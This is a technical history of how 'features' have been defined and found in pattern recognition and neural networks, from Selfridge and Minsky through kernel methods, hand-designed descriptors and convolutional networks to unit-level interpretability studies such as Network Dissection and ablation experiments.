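Selfridge had already proposed a way for a machine to find new measurements. In Minsky's explanation, the machine starts with a few operations on pictures. One removes every point that is not on the boundary of a solid region, another leaves only the corners, and a third counts the remaining points. Applied in that order, they give 4 for a solid square and 3 for a solid triangle. Most other sequences give useless numbers. The machine tries random sequences on labelled examples of A and O, discards those that give similar results for both letters, and builds new sequences that resemble the successful ones. The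 machine thus builds its own measurements from operations supplied by a person, and these measurements may have no name in any language.

Minsky also says that each unit in Pandemonium outputs a level of confidence that its target is present. Barlow later interpreted a neuron's firing rate in much the same way, but he was proposing a hypothesis about animals, while the engineers were making a design decision.

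### Feature vectors, extraction and selection

Minsky used the word "property" for a test that every figure either passes or fails. With three properties, "rectilinear", "connected" and "containing a loop", a square becomes the list (1, 1, 1) and a circle (0, 1, 1). Engineers now call such a list a feature vector, and its entries can be any numbers. Feature extraction means computing the list from the raw data, and feature selection means deciding which entries to keep.

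The task is to tell vertical edges from horizontal ones. The filters for vertical and horizontal edges can serve as the extraction step. The program applies both filters to each 3×3 patch and also adds up the brightness of the nine pixels.

| Patch | Vertical filter | Horizontal filter | Total brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical edge, full contrast | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Vertical edge, two-thirds contrast | 2 | 0 | 2 |
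| Horizontal edge, full contrast | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Horizontal edge, two-thirds contrast | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Each row is a feature vector that replaces nine pixels with three numbers. Total brightness doesn't help separate the classes, so an engineer would drop it. Either filter alone is enough to classify these four patches, so the engineer can also drop the horizontal filter and use the rule "vertical if the vertical filter gives more than 1", which makes no mistakes.

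Kohavi and John (1997) describe several problems where the features relevant to the problem differ from those that give the highest accuracy on new data. The horizontal filter is relevant but dispensable. An irrelevant feature can also be necessary. Suppose a classifier can only add up weighted features and check whether the total is above 0. To apply the rule "more than 1", it needs an extra feature that is always 1 and has a weight of −1, even though a constant contains no information about the patch.

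Whether a feature is useful therefore depends on the classifier and on the other features. The direct way to find the best set is to train the classifier on every subset and compare the results, but thirty features have more than a billion subsets, so the program has to search selectively. Kohavi and John found that hill-climbing worked less well than best-first search, which keeps a list of promising subsets and can return to an earlier one.

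Combining features raises a further problem, which Minsky's survey set out for yes-or-no properties. Let *p* be the probability that an object in class *j* has property *i*, let *q* = 1 − *p*, and let *f* be how common the class is. If the properties are independent within each class, the best guess is the class with the largest value of

$$f_j\prod_{i\ \text{present}}p_{ij}\prod_{i\ \text{absent}}q_{ij}$$

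Suppose that A and H are equally common, that 90 per cent of the A's and 5 per cent of the H's have a closed loop, and that 10 per cent of the A's and 90 per cent of the H's have two uprights. An image with two uprights and no loop scores 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for A and 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 for H, which favours H by about 86 to 1. If the engineer includes the uprights test twice, the ratio rises to about 770 to 1 with no new evidence. Minsky called independence a very strong condition. Without it, the general solution needs a separate cell for each combination of properties, or 2ⁿ cells for *n* properties.

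Early experiments did not settle how elaborate the individual measurements should be. Minsky reported that single points of the image worked surprisingly well for letters of standard size and position, and that a program by Doyle with much more sophisticated properties did excellently without such standardising. In *A Pattern Recognition Program that Generates, Evaluates, and Adjusts its Own Operators*, Uhr and Vossler saw no published results showing that powerful built-in operations like Doyle's did better than individual cells of the image grid. Their program generated its own measurements and discarded the poor ones.

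The measurements in Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron were largely random. In its usual form, units with random, fixed connections to an artificial retina each compute a simple sum, and training changes only the weights from those units to the output. Minsky thought that random connections had almost no chance of producing enough useful properties for recognising an abstract pattern such as "figures having two separated parts". Rosenblatt (1962) regarded the perceptron as a brain model first and a pattern recogniser second, so he would probably have replied that recognising such patterns was not its main purpose.

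### A feature space made by a formula

Instead of choosing measurements one at a time, an engineer can generate them all with a formula. In kernel methods, a feature map is a function φ that sends each input to a point in a new space, the feature space. (It has nothing to do with the grid of activations that a filter produces.) For an input with two numbers, the quadratic map is

$$\varphi(x_1,x_2)=\big(x_1^2,\ \sqrt2\,x_1x_2,\ x_2^2\big)$$

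Suppose a classifier has to separate points inside the circle *x*₁² + *x*₂² = 1 from points outside it. No straight line in the original plane can do this. In the feature space, the sum of the first and third coordinates is less than 1 for every point inside and more than 1 for every point outside, so a flat plane separates them.

The middle coordinate can serve the same function as the mixed cell in the lever task, where a monkey presses if a light or a tone comes on but not both. If each input is either 0 or 1, the weights (1, −√2, 1) give *x*₁² − 2*x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₂², which is 1 for either signal alone and 0 for both or neither.

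The √2 is there to make a shortcut possible. Many classifiers need only the inner product of two feature vectors, which comes from multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For the quadratic map this is

$$K(x,y)=\varphi(x)\cdot\varphi(y)=(x_1y_1+x_2y_2)^2$$

For *x* = (1, 2) and *y* = (3, 1), applying φ to both and taking the inner product gives 9 + 12 + 4 = 25. Squaring the inner product of *x* and *y* gives the same result, (3 + 2)² = 25, without computing φ. The function *K* is called the kernel, and it serves as a measure of similarity between inputs. For a 16×16 image, the quadratic map has 32,896 coordinates, but computing the kernel takes only one inner product over 256 pixels and a squaring. Some kernels correspond to feature spaces with infinitely many dimensions.

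A kernel classifier never computes or detects the features its kernel implies, but it behaves as if it had used them. The engineer chooses the kernel rather than the individual features, and training determines only their weights.

### 3,780 numbers for a standing person

By the early 2000s, engineers were putting most of their effort into designing measurements by hand. Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs's *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (2005) became one of the standard designs. It determines whether a window of 64 by 128 pixels contains an upright person. The program works as follows:

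1. At each pixel, it subtracts the brightness of the left neighbour from that of the right, and does the same vertically. The filter is (−1, 0, 1), a single row of the nine-weight filter. If the two differences are 30 and 40, the gradient has a strength of √(30² + 40²) = 50 and an angle of about 53°.
2. It divides the window into cells of 8×8 pixels and gives each cell a histogram with nine bins, which cover the angles from 0° to 180° in steps of 20°. Each pixel votes with the strength of its gradient. An angle of 53° lies between the bins centred on 50° and 70°, so the first gets about 42 of the 50 and the second about 8. The program also shares votes between neighbouring cells in a similar way.
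3. It groups the cells into overlapping blocks of 2×2 and divides the 36 numbers in each block by their overall size, so that a person in shade and a person in sunlight give similar results.
4. It joins all the blocks into one list.

The window is 8 cells wide and 16 cells high, so a 2×2 block fits in 7 × 15 positions. The length of the vector is

$$7\times15\ \text{blocks}\times4\ \text{cells}\times9\ \text{angles}=3780$$

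Most cells appear in four blocks, and each block scales them differently. A linear classifier then multiplies each of the 3,780 numbers by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. To search a whole photograph, the program repeats this at every position and at several scales.

Dalal and Triggs tested nearly every step by changing it and counting the errors. Blurring the image slightly before taking the gradients, a common practice, reduced the share of people found from 89 to 80 per cent at a rate of one false alarm per 10,000 windows. Dividing the gradient angles more finely helped up to about nine bins. None of the 3,780 numbers describing each window stands for a head or a leg. Dalal and Triggs examined the blocks with the most weight and found that the detector relied mainly on the contrast between a person's outline and the background, especially around the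 head, shoulders and feet.

Paul Viola and Michael Jones had taken a different approach to detecting faces in 2001. Each of their features is the brightness of one or more rectangles minus that of their neighbours. With a precomputed table, finding the total inside any rectangle takes only four look-ups. A window of 24 by 24 pixels allows about 160,000 such features, far more than it has pixels. Viola and Jones designed this pool, but a training procedure called boosting selects from it one feature at a time, favouring those that correct the mistakes of the features already chosen. The first two it picked compare the eyes with the cheeks below them and with the bridge of the nose between them. Those two rule out roughly half of all non-faces while keeping almost every face, so the program computes the other 6,000 or so features only where a face remains possible.

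### How much of this came from the cortex

The design of gradient histograms looks much like Hubel and Wiesel's scheme. The first step responds to contrast at a particular angle, as a simple cell does. Adding up the votes within each image cell discards the exact position, as a complex cell does. David Lowe's image descriptor SIFT was the model for much of Dalal and Triggs's design, and Lowe explicitly credited a 1997 proposal by Edelman, Intrator and Poggio that was based on complex cells in the primary visual cortex.

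But engineers kept the resemblance to biological vision only where it helped. Dalal and Triggs also tried circular blocks whose divisions grow larger away from the centre, partly because the primate cortex maps the visual field in a similar way. The best versions were small and had very few rings, so little of that arrangement remained. Viola and Jones knew that their rectangles were crude compared with filters that can be steered to any angle, but accepted this because rectangles were faster to compute. I would not read much biology into a design whose parts were chosen by comparing error rates, although it is interesting that features measuring contrast at an angle so often did best.

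### Fukushima's S-cells and C-cells

Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron (1980) followed the cortex more closely and learned its own filters. Its layers alternate between S-cells, modelled on simple cells, and C-cells, modelled on complex cells. An S-cell responds to a particular small pattern in the layer below. Fukushima arranged S-cells in planes, and all the cells in a plane respond to the same pattern in different places. A C-cell responds if any of a group of neighbouring S-cells in one plane responds, so the pattern can shift a little without changing the C-cell's output. After three pairs of S- and C-layers, a cell in the last layer receives input from the entire 16×16 image.

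An S-cell also has a partial remedy for the confusion between pattern and contrast. Let *e* be the excitation from inputs that match its pattern, and let *h* be an inhibition that grows with the overall activity in its receptive field. Apart from a constant factor, its output is

$$u=\max\Big(0,\ \frac{1+e}{1+h}-1\Big)$$

With *e* = 3 and *h* = 1, the output is 1. At ten times the contrast, *e* = 30 and *h* = 10, and the output is about 1.8. As the contrast rises further, the output approaches *e*/*h* − 1, which is 2 here, but never exceeds it. For strong inputs, the output therefore depends mostly on how well the pattern matches.

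Fukushima trained the network without labels. When an image appears, the S-cell that responds most strongly in its neighbourhood strengthens its connections to the active inputs, and every other cell in its plane receives the same change. In a computer simulation, he repeatedly showed the network the digits 0 to 4. Each digit eventually excited a different C-cell in the last layer, wherever the digit appeared on the grid and even if it was slightly distorted.

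A pattern becomes a feature in this network because it recurs, which is close to Barlow's dogma that trigger features match redundant patterns in the input. The training does not depend on whether the pattern helps to tell one digit from another. Other researchers also used learning without labels to find features. The first volume of *Parallel Distributed Processing*, by Rumelhart and others (1986), has a chapter called "Feature Discovery by Competitive Learning".

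### Hidden units as features of the task

Engineers wanted useful features, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams used training to find them. Their 1986 article in *Nature* popularised back-propagation, a method for adjusting every weight in a network with several layers. The units between input and output are called hidden units, and no one specifies what they compute. The three wrote that, as a result of training, these units "come to represent important features of the task domain".

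The method measures the network's error on the training examples and calculates how much a small change in each weight would reduce it. Let *x* be the activation of input *i*, and let δ be the sensitivity of the error to a unit's weighted sum. For a hidden unit *j* whose outputs go to units *k*,

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_{ij}}=x_i\,\delta_j,\qquad \delta_j=f'(s_j)\sum_k w_{jk}\,\delta_k$$

Here *s* is the unit's weighted sum, and *f*′ is the slope of its non-linear function at *s*. The second equation contains the unit's outgoing weights, so if they are all zero, δ is zero and the incoming weights don't change. A unit's receptive field therefore develops according to its output's effect on later units, an effect Lehky and Sejnowski soon called the unit's projective field.

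One example in the article is small enough to follow completely. The network receives a row of six zeros and ones and has to report whether the row is symmetrical about its middle. It learned to do this with two hidden units. The weights of each unit were equal in size and opposite in sign on the two sides of the middle, and their sizes were in the ratio 1:2:4. A simplified version has the weights

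$$(1,\ 2,\ 4,\ -4,\ -2,\ -1)$$

The symmetrical row 101101 gives 1 + 4 − 4 − 1 = 0, while 101100 gives 1. Because of the ratio, each of the eight possible left halves gives a different total, so only a matching right half can cancel it. The second hidden unit has the same weights with the signs reversed. Any asymmetrical row therefore activates one of the two units, and the output unit indicates symmetry only if both are off.

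The solution is good, but few engineers would have put it on a list of measurements. It is also hard to name, because each hidden unit responds to half of the asymmetrical rows, those in which one particular side has the larger weighted sum under the weights that training happened to produce.

In a second example, the network learned facts about two family trees, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people. Each person had a separate input unit, which gave no information about nationality or generation. Six hidden units had to encode the person. After training, one of them mostly encoded nationality, another generation, and another the branch of the family. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams could recognise these properties because they knew the trees. Training produced these units because such distinctions help to predict who is related to whom.

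### Shared weights and the feature map

Yann LeCun and colleagues combined the two lines of work in 1989, in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*. Their network applies the same small filter at many positions, as the neocognitron does, but learns its filters by back-propagation from labelled digits. They called the grid of units that share one filter a "feature map", and the term has kept that meaning in work on convolutional networks.

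The reasoning behind the sharing was that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is probably worth detecting elsewhere. It also saves a great many parameters. The first hidden layer has 12 maps of 8×8 units, or 768 units, and each unit looks at a 5×5 patch and has a bias of its own. Compare the number of values to learn without and with sharing:

$$768\times(25+1)=19{,}968\qquad\text{and}\qquad 12\times25+768=1{,}068$$

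The whole network has 64,660 connections but only 9,760 independent parameters. LeCun's team trained it on 7,291 digits, mostly from envelopes that passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. The network misclassified 5 per cent of 2,007 new digits.

People still made important choices. A separate program had found each digit and scaled it to 16×16 pixels. The team had decided on the size of the filters, the number of maps and the use of weight sharing, but they no longer chose the content of the filters. The assumption that a feature is local and can occur anywhere was now part of the architecture, so finding such features in the trained network is not evidence that the task required them.

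### The ImageNet result of 2012

For the next two decades, hand-designed descriptors remained the usual choice for photographs. The 2012 ImageNet competition compared them directly with features found by training. Entrants had about 1.2 million labelled training images in 1,000 categories, and their programs could make five guesses for each test image. The best entry from Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton missed the right label in all five guesses for 15.3 per cent of the images. The runner-up, which combined classifiers built on several kinds of hand-designed descriptor, missed it for 26.2 per cent.

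Part of that gap came from averaging several networks, some of which had trained on additional images. A single network trained without those images had an error of 18.2 per cent, still far ahead of its rivals. It had about 60 million parameters in five convolutional and three fully connected layers, and trained for five to six days on two graphics processors. The result does not show that learned features alone caused the improvement, since the network also had far more adjustable parameters and computing power than its rivals. But the learned features worked well enough that few groups went back to designing their own.

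Krizhevsky and colleagues printed the first layer's 96 filters, each 11×11 pixels in three colours, as small pictures. Many show stripes at various angles and spatial frequencies, and others show blobs of colour. The team split the layer between two processors, and the filters on one mostly did not depend on colour, while those on the other were mostly specific to it. This division appeared in every run, whatever the random starting weights.

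The striped first-layer filters look like the receptive fields of simple cells, although nobody designed them to. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field had trained a model to reconstruct patches of natural scenes from as few active units as possible, and it also learned localised striped filters, even though it had no objects to classify. The agreement probably reflects the statistics of photographs, since very different objectives lead to the same kind of filter. It is weaker evidence that the later layers resemble later stages of visual processing in the brain. First-layer filters are also unusually easy to interpret, because their weights apply directly to pixels and can be displayed as an image. Fourth-layer weights apply to the outputs of third-layer units, so a picture of them means little.

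The last hidden layer of the 2012 network has 4,096 units, and the output layer takes weighted sums of their activations, just as the pedestrian detector's linear classifier takes a weighted sum of 3,780 numbers. Researchers soon used activations from such networks as input features for other classifiers on new tasks. Unlike the pedestrian detector's features, the 4,096 formulas came from training rather than from an engineer, and researchers still had to find out what each one measured.

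So a feature had become something that researchers find inside a network, though it still had to be useful. Training enforces this only loosely, because it reduces the error of the whole network and does not test each unit separately. Two units can duplicate each other, and a unit can do little without the others. The 2012 network partly corrected this with dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in two layers for each training example. Krizhevsky and colleagues reasoned that a unit then has to learn something useful in combination with many different sets of other units. Dropout makes units more like Selfridge's nearly independent subdemons, but it doesn't guarantee that any one unit measures something a person could name.

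### Feature learning as a change in a kernel

Theorists of deep learning use the word in another way, which descends from kernel methods. In 2018 Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed that a sufficiently wide network, with suitable starting weights, trains like a kernel method. The relevant feature map φ sends an input to the list of sensitivities of the network's output *f* to each of its weights θ, and the kernel is

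$$K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')$$

Two inputs are similar under this kernel if adjusting the weights to raise the output for one also raises it for the other. In the limit of infinite width, the kernel does not change during training. Training then only finds the best way to combine coordinates fixed by the random starting weights, much as in Rosenblatt's perceptron. Theorists say that such a network does not learn features, whereas one whose kernel changes during training does. Greg Yang and Edward Hu (2021) gave a closely related definition, based on whether training still noticeably changes the activations of the hidden units as the network becomes infinitely wide.

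A network with one hidden unit and no non-linear function is enough to show the idea. Let it compute *f* = *a*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂). Its kernel is

$$K(x,x')=(w\cdot x)(w\cdot x')+a^2\,(x\cdot x')$$

The network starts with *a* = 1 and both *w*'s at 0. Training it in very small steps on uncorrelated inputs until it computes 2√3 *x*₁ brings it to *a* = 2 and *w* = (√3, 0). The kernel gave both inputs equal weight at the start, but now gives *x*₁ a weight of 7 and *x*₂ a weight of 4, so the network has become more sensitive to the input that matters. If *a* starts at 100 instead, *w*₁ has to grow only to about 0.035 to produce the same function. The two weights in the kernel then differ by about one part in eight million, and by the theorists' standard almost no feature learning has happened.

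Yet both networks compute the same thing, and in both the hidden unit ends up responding only to *x*₁, so someone who inspected only the finished weights would find the same feature in each. This is partly because *w* started at exactly zero. With large random starting weights, the unit in the second network would have stayed mostly random. The kernel definition is about how much training changed the network, while interpretability researchers usually ask what is in the network now.

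Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, try to connect the two questions. They study networks with one hidden layer that start from very small weights, the opposite extreme from the kernel regime. The error of such a network often stays level for a long time, drops suddenly, then levels off again. During a plateau, each dormant unit slowly turns towards a direction that correlates with the remaining error. Eventually one unit grows large enough to affect the output, the error drops, and the active units readjust together. Kunin and colleagues treat each drop as the acquisition of a feature.

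To decide which unit will activate next, they calculate a "utility" for each dormant unit:

$$\mathcal U_i=\mathbb E_x\big[\,f_i(x)\cdot r(x)\,\big]$$

Here *f* is the unit's contribution to the output, *r* is the part of the correct answer that the active units still get wrong, and the average is over the inputs. Utility is high when the unit's contribution points the same way as the remaining error. This resembles how boosting picks the next rectangle filter, except that the unit can also change what it measures while it is inactive.

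In networks trained to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2, the method predicts that the units learn waves of different frequencies, starting with those that have the largest coefficients. The proofs and derivations cover only simple networks, and Kunin and colleagues say that what features neural networks learn, and how, remains an open question. They also note that mechanistic interpretability lacks a theory that formally defines a feature or predicts when one will emerge.

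## Naming what the units of image networks detect, 2009 to 2019

From 2009, researchers studied trained image networks much as physiologists had studied the cortex. They picked a unit, looked for images that excited it and named the unit after those images. But they could also show a unit a million images, read every weight and switch off any unit, so they could test objections that physiologists had mostly been able only to argue about.

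### Computing the strongest stimulus

The simplest way to find out what excites a unit is to run many images through the network and keep those that give the highest activation. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, pointed out that someone then still has to work out what these images have in common and which part of each one matters. They proposed computing the best image instead, and called the method activation maximization. It keeps the network's weights θ fixed and looks for

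$$x^*=\arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho} h_{ij}(\theta,x)$$

Here *h* is the activation of unit *i* in layer *j*, and ‖*x*‖ is the overall size of the image, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. Without a limit on size, the search could often raise the activation just by increasing the contrast. The steps are:

1. Start with random pixel values between 0 and 1.
2. Calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect the unit's activation.
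3. Change all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it.
4. Rescale the image to the average size of the training images.
5. Repeat until the activation hardly rises any more.

If we start the nine-weight filter from a patch in which each row is (0, 0, 1), instead of from random pixels, the activation is 3. The sensitivity to each pixel is its weight, so a step of size 1 changes each row to (−1, 0, 2). Rescaling the patch to its original size gives rows of about (−0.45, 0, 0.89) and an activation of 4.0. With further steps, the rows approach (−0.71, 0, 0.71), a scaled copy of the filter, with an activation of 4.2.

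Pixels in a photograph can't be darker than black, so we could limit each pixel to values between 0 and 1 instead of limiting the overall size. The highest possible activation is then 3, and the middle column can take any value. The computed picture therefore depends on the constraint as well as the unit. Erhan and colleagues tried the 0-to-1 limit on their digit networks and got worse pictures.

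Their networks had learned, without labels, from handwritten digits and from 12×12-pixel patches of photographs. They ran the search from nine random starts per unit, and most starts led to roughly the same picture. The search produced shapes like incomplete digits for some third-layer units in the digit networks, and corners for some units in a photograph network. They also fed each picture to the other units in the layer, and it mostly excited only the unit they had made it for. With 20×20-pixel patches, however, the search no longer settled on a single picture.

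For larger networks, pictures computed this way tend to look like noise. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) added further constraints that made them easier to recognise. Other researchers searched only among images from a second network trained to generate realistic pictures. These pictures are easier to name, but some of their realism comes from the generator. *Feature Visualization* argues for computing pictures because doing so separates what causes a unit to respond from what merely tends to accompany the cause.

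### A face unit and a cat unit

*Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011), inspired by grandmother cells, tested whether a network could develop a unit for faces without labels showing which images contained one. They took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained a network with a billion adjustable weights to reconstruct the frames from sparse activity. Training took three days on 1,000 machines.

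The test set contained 37,000 new images, of which 13,026 were faces. Each unit's score was the highest share of images it sorted correctly at any of 20 thresholds.

| Method | Images sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| Always answering "no face" | 64.8% |
| Best unit in the same network before training | 67.0% |
| Best unit after training without face images | 72.5% |
| Best of 100,000 image patches used as filters | 74.0% |
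| Best unit after normal training | 81.7% |

Le and colleagues chose the best unit and its threshold using the test images themselves, which inflates the measured accuracy. But they did the same for the untrained network and got only 67 per cent, so selection explains little of the improvement. When they removed the faces from the training images, accuracy fell to 72.5 per cent. This resembles the result from kittens reared among stripes, whose cells came to prefer what the kittens had seen.

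The best units for human bodies and cat faces reached 76.7 and 74.8 per cent accuracy, again compared with 64.8 per cent for always answering "no". When Le and colleagues computed the strongest stimulus for the cat unit, they got a blurred cat's face. The result is striking for a network trained without labels, but the name "cat detector" overstates the accuracy of a unit that misclassified about one image in four. The face unit also made about 6,800 mistakes on the 37,000 images.

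### From activations back to pixels

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, traced individual activations back to the parts of a real photograph that produced them. Their network closely resembled AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner. Its max-pooling steps kept only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. Zeiler and Fergus ran a photograph through the network and recorded where each of these maxima was. They then set all but one activation in a chosen layer to zero and went back down layer by layer. At each layer they put the values back in the recorded positions, replaced negative numbers with 0 and applied the layer's filters in reverse. The result is a picture of the parts of the photograph that produced the remaining activation.

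They did this for the nine strongest activations of each filter. Second-layer filters responded to corners and to combinations of edge and colour, third-layer filters to textures such as mesh, and fourth-layer filters to things like dogs' faces and birds' legs. In the fifth layer, some filters responded to whole objects, including keyboards and dogs in various poses. The photographs for one fifth-layer filter seemed to have little in common until the reconstructions showed that the filter responded to grass in the background. Someone naming it from the photographs alone would probably have looked at the objects in the foreground.

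To check the reconstructions, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph. When the square covered the part that appeared in the reconstruction, the filter's activity fell sharply. The same test showed that a filter can respond strongly without determining the network's classification. In one photograph, the most active fifth-layer filter responded to faces, but the classification depended on a dog.

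*Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reports that the method produced no recognisable structure in the higher layers of a network without max-pooling. Some of the clarity of the original pictures probably came from the positions recorded during max-pooling, which are information about the photograph rather than the filter.

### An overlap score for 1,197 concepts

All these methods rely on a person to look at pictures and judge what a unit detects. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced that judgment with a calculation. The researchers combined several image collections into one dataset, Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts: objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, so they record where in a picture something such as a lamp appears.

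For each unit, the program finds the activation that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions in all the images. It enlarges the unit's grid of activations to the size of each image and marks the places above that threshold. It then compares the marked pixels *M* with the pixels *L* that carry a given label, adding up over the images:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\sum |M\cap L|}{\sum |M\cup L|}$$

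The score, called intersection over union, is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. A unit counts as a detector for its highest-scoring concept if the score is above 0.04, which is a low threshold. For example, if a unit marks 100 pixels, lamps cover 400, and 20 pixels are in both sets, the score is 20/480, or about 0.042. The unit counts as a lamp detector even though 80 per cent of the pixels it marks are not lamp and it misses 95 per cent of the lamp pixels. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. Some units far exceeded the threshold, scoring above 0.25 for buses and aeroplanes.

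In a longer account, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) compared the automatic labels with human judgement, using an AlexNet trained to recognise places such as kitchens and beaches. The last column covers only units that people could describe.

| Layer | Units | Units people could describe | Colours and textures | Parts, objects and scenes | Automatic labels people accepted |
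|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 55 | 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 108 | 137 | 54% |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 35 | 151 | 71% |

(The few units missing from the middle columns responded to materials.)

The scene networks had units for objects even though they were trained without object labels. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, examined the last convolutional layer of a larger scene network, VGG-16. The 512 units in that layer matched 51 classes of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One unit responded to aeroplanes, and a threshold on its activation distinguished aeroplanes from other objects in a separate dataset with 85.6 per cent accuracy, with the two groups weighted equally.

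### Single units and random directions

Dissection names single units, an approach that Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had already questioned in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They collected the images that most excited a unit, then did the same for random directions, which are randomly weighted combinations of units. The images for a random direction seemed to belong together just as well. For one such direction in a digit network, they shared a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the information lies in the whole space of activations rather than in the individual units.

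They judged this by eye, from the few images with the largest activations along each direction. That is weak evidence, because a trained network tends to give similar images similar activations, so the top images for almost any direction will resemble one another.

*Network Dissection* made a count possible. If random directions are as good as units, then replacing the units with random mixtures should not reduce the number of concepts they match. Mathematically, this replacement is a rotation of the axes. Take the vertical-edge and horizontal-edge units, with activations *V* and *H*, and rotate by 45°:

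$$V'=\frac{V-H}{\sqrt2},\qquad H'=\frac{V+H}{\sqrt2}$$

A full-contrast vertical edge changes from (3, 0) to (2.1, 2.1), and a horizontal one from (0, 3) to (−2.1, 2.1). No information is lost, since rotating back recovers the original numbers. But *H*′ now gives the same response to both edges, so neither "vertical" nor "horizontal" is an accurate name for it.

Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 fifth-layer units of a scene-trained AlexNet, and the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80 per cent. Partial rotations reduced it by less. After the later layers were retrained, they reached an accuracy of 51.7 per cent with rotated activations and 51.9 per cent without rotation. Units are therefore easier for people to interpret than random directions, but the network's accuracy does not depend on their interpretability.

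This experiment largely refutes the claim that units are no better than random directions, but it does not compare units with directions chosen to fit a concept. Other work had found units that seemed hard to describe without such directions. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes a unit whose computed picture combined a yellow dog with a bathtub, whatever image the search started from. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives polysemantic units like this as one of the main reasons researchers came to prefer directions, and notes that well-chosen directions often encode a single feature.

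### What deleting a unit does

A unit with a clear name might still contribute little to the network's answers. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, fixed one unit's activation at zero at a time and measured how much worse the network became. They wanted to know whether the damage depended on the unit's class selectivity, for which they adapted a measure from neuroscience:

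$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

The first average is the unit's activation for the class that excites it most, and the second is its activation for all the other classes. A unit that averages 8 for cats and 2 for everything else scores 0.6.

In a network for handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less, although this was mostly due to the early layers. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units, or finding the stimuli that activate them most strongly, "may be misleading". They also noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features, so a unit that responded only to fur would score low because many classes of animal have fur.

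Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that an average over all classes hides the damage from deleting a unit. In a network that recognises 365 kinds of place, deleting a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points on one class lowers the average over 365 classes by only 0.06 points. A unit's class selectivity predicted the overall damage poorly, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but predicted the greatest damage to any single class well.

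Bau and colleagues extended the test to groups of units in VGG-16. They measured how well the network distinguished each kind of place from all the others, a task where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. For ski resorts, the four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units deleted from the last convolutional layer | Accuracy on ski resorts |
|---|---|
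| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% |

Deleting the 20 units lowered the network's accuracy across all 365 classes by less than one percentage point. The results were similar for the other classes. Units that matched concepts well also tended to be important to several classes, which is good evidence that the names describe something the network uses.

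These experiments used trained networks. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) pointed out in *Selectivity considered harmful* that deleting units cannot show whether a network needed to learn selective units, and that the results can mislead when several units do the same job. They therefore penalised class selectivity during training, and found that they could reduce it considerably with little or no loss of accuracy. So a trained network can depend on its bed unit even if another network could do the same task without one.

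### The Monarch butterfly unit

Jeffrey Bowers, who had defended grandmother cells in the brain, helped test whether image networks contain anything similar. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) applied several measures of selectivity to the same units in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Earlier researchers had called a unit an object detector if more than 75 per cent of the 60 images that activated it most showed the same object. By that standard, one unit in the sixth layer was an excellent detector of Monarch butterflies, which appeared in 59 of its 60 images.

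But the test set contained 1,241 Monarchs, of which 1,182 were not among the top 60 and 72 produced no activation at all. Gale and colleagues also looked for the threshold that best separated Monarchs from other images, and more than 99 per cent of the images above it showed something else. They found no hidden unit in the network that responded more strongly to every member of a class than to any other image.

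The 99 per cent sounds worse than it is, because only about one image in 580 showed a Monarch. In this set of 721,536 images, a unit that exceeded its threshold for 90 per cent of Monarchs and 10 per cent of other images would do so for about 1,100 Monarchs and 72,000 other images, so over 98 per cent would be false alarms. With equal numbers of both, 90 per cent of the images above the threshold would be Monarchs. The aeroplane unit's 85.6 per cent came from a measure that weights the two groups equally, so that unit could also produce mostly false alarms if aeroplanes were rare.

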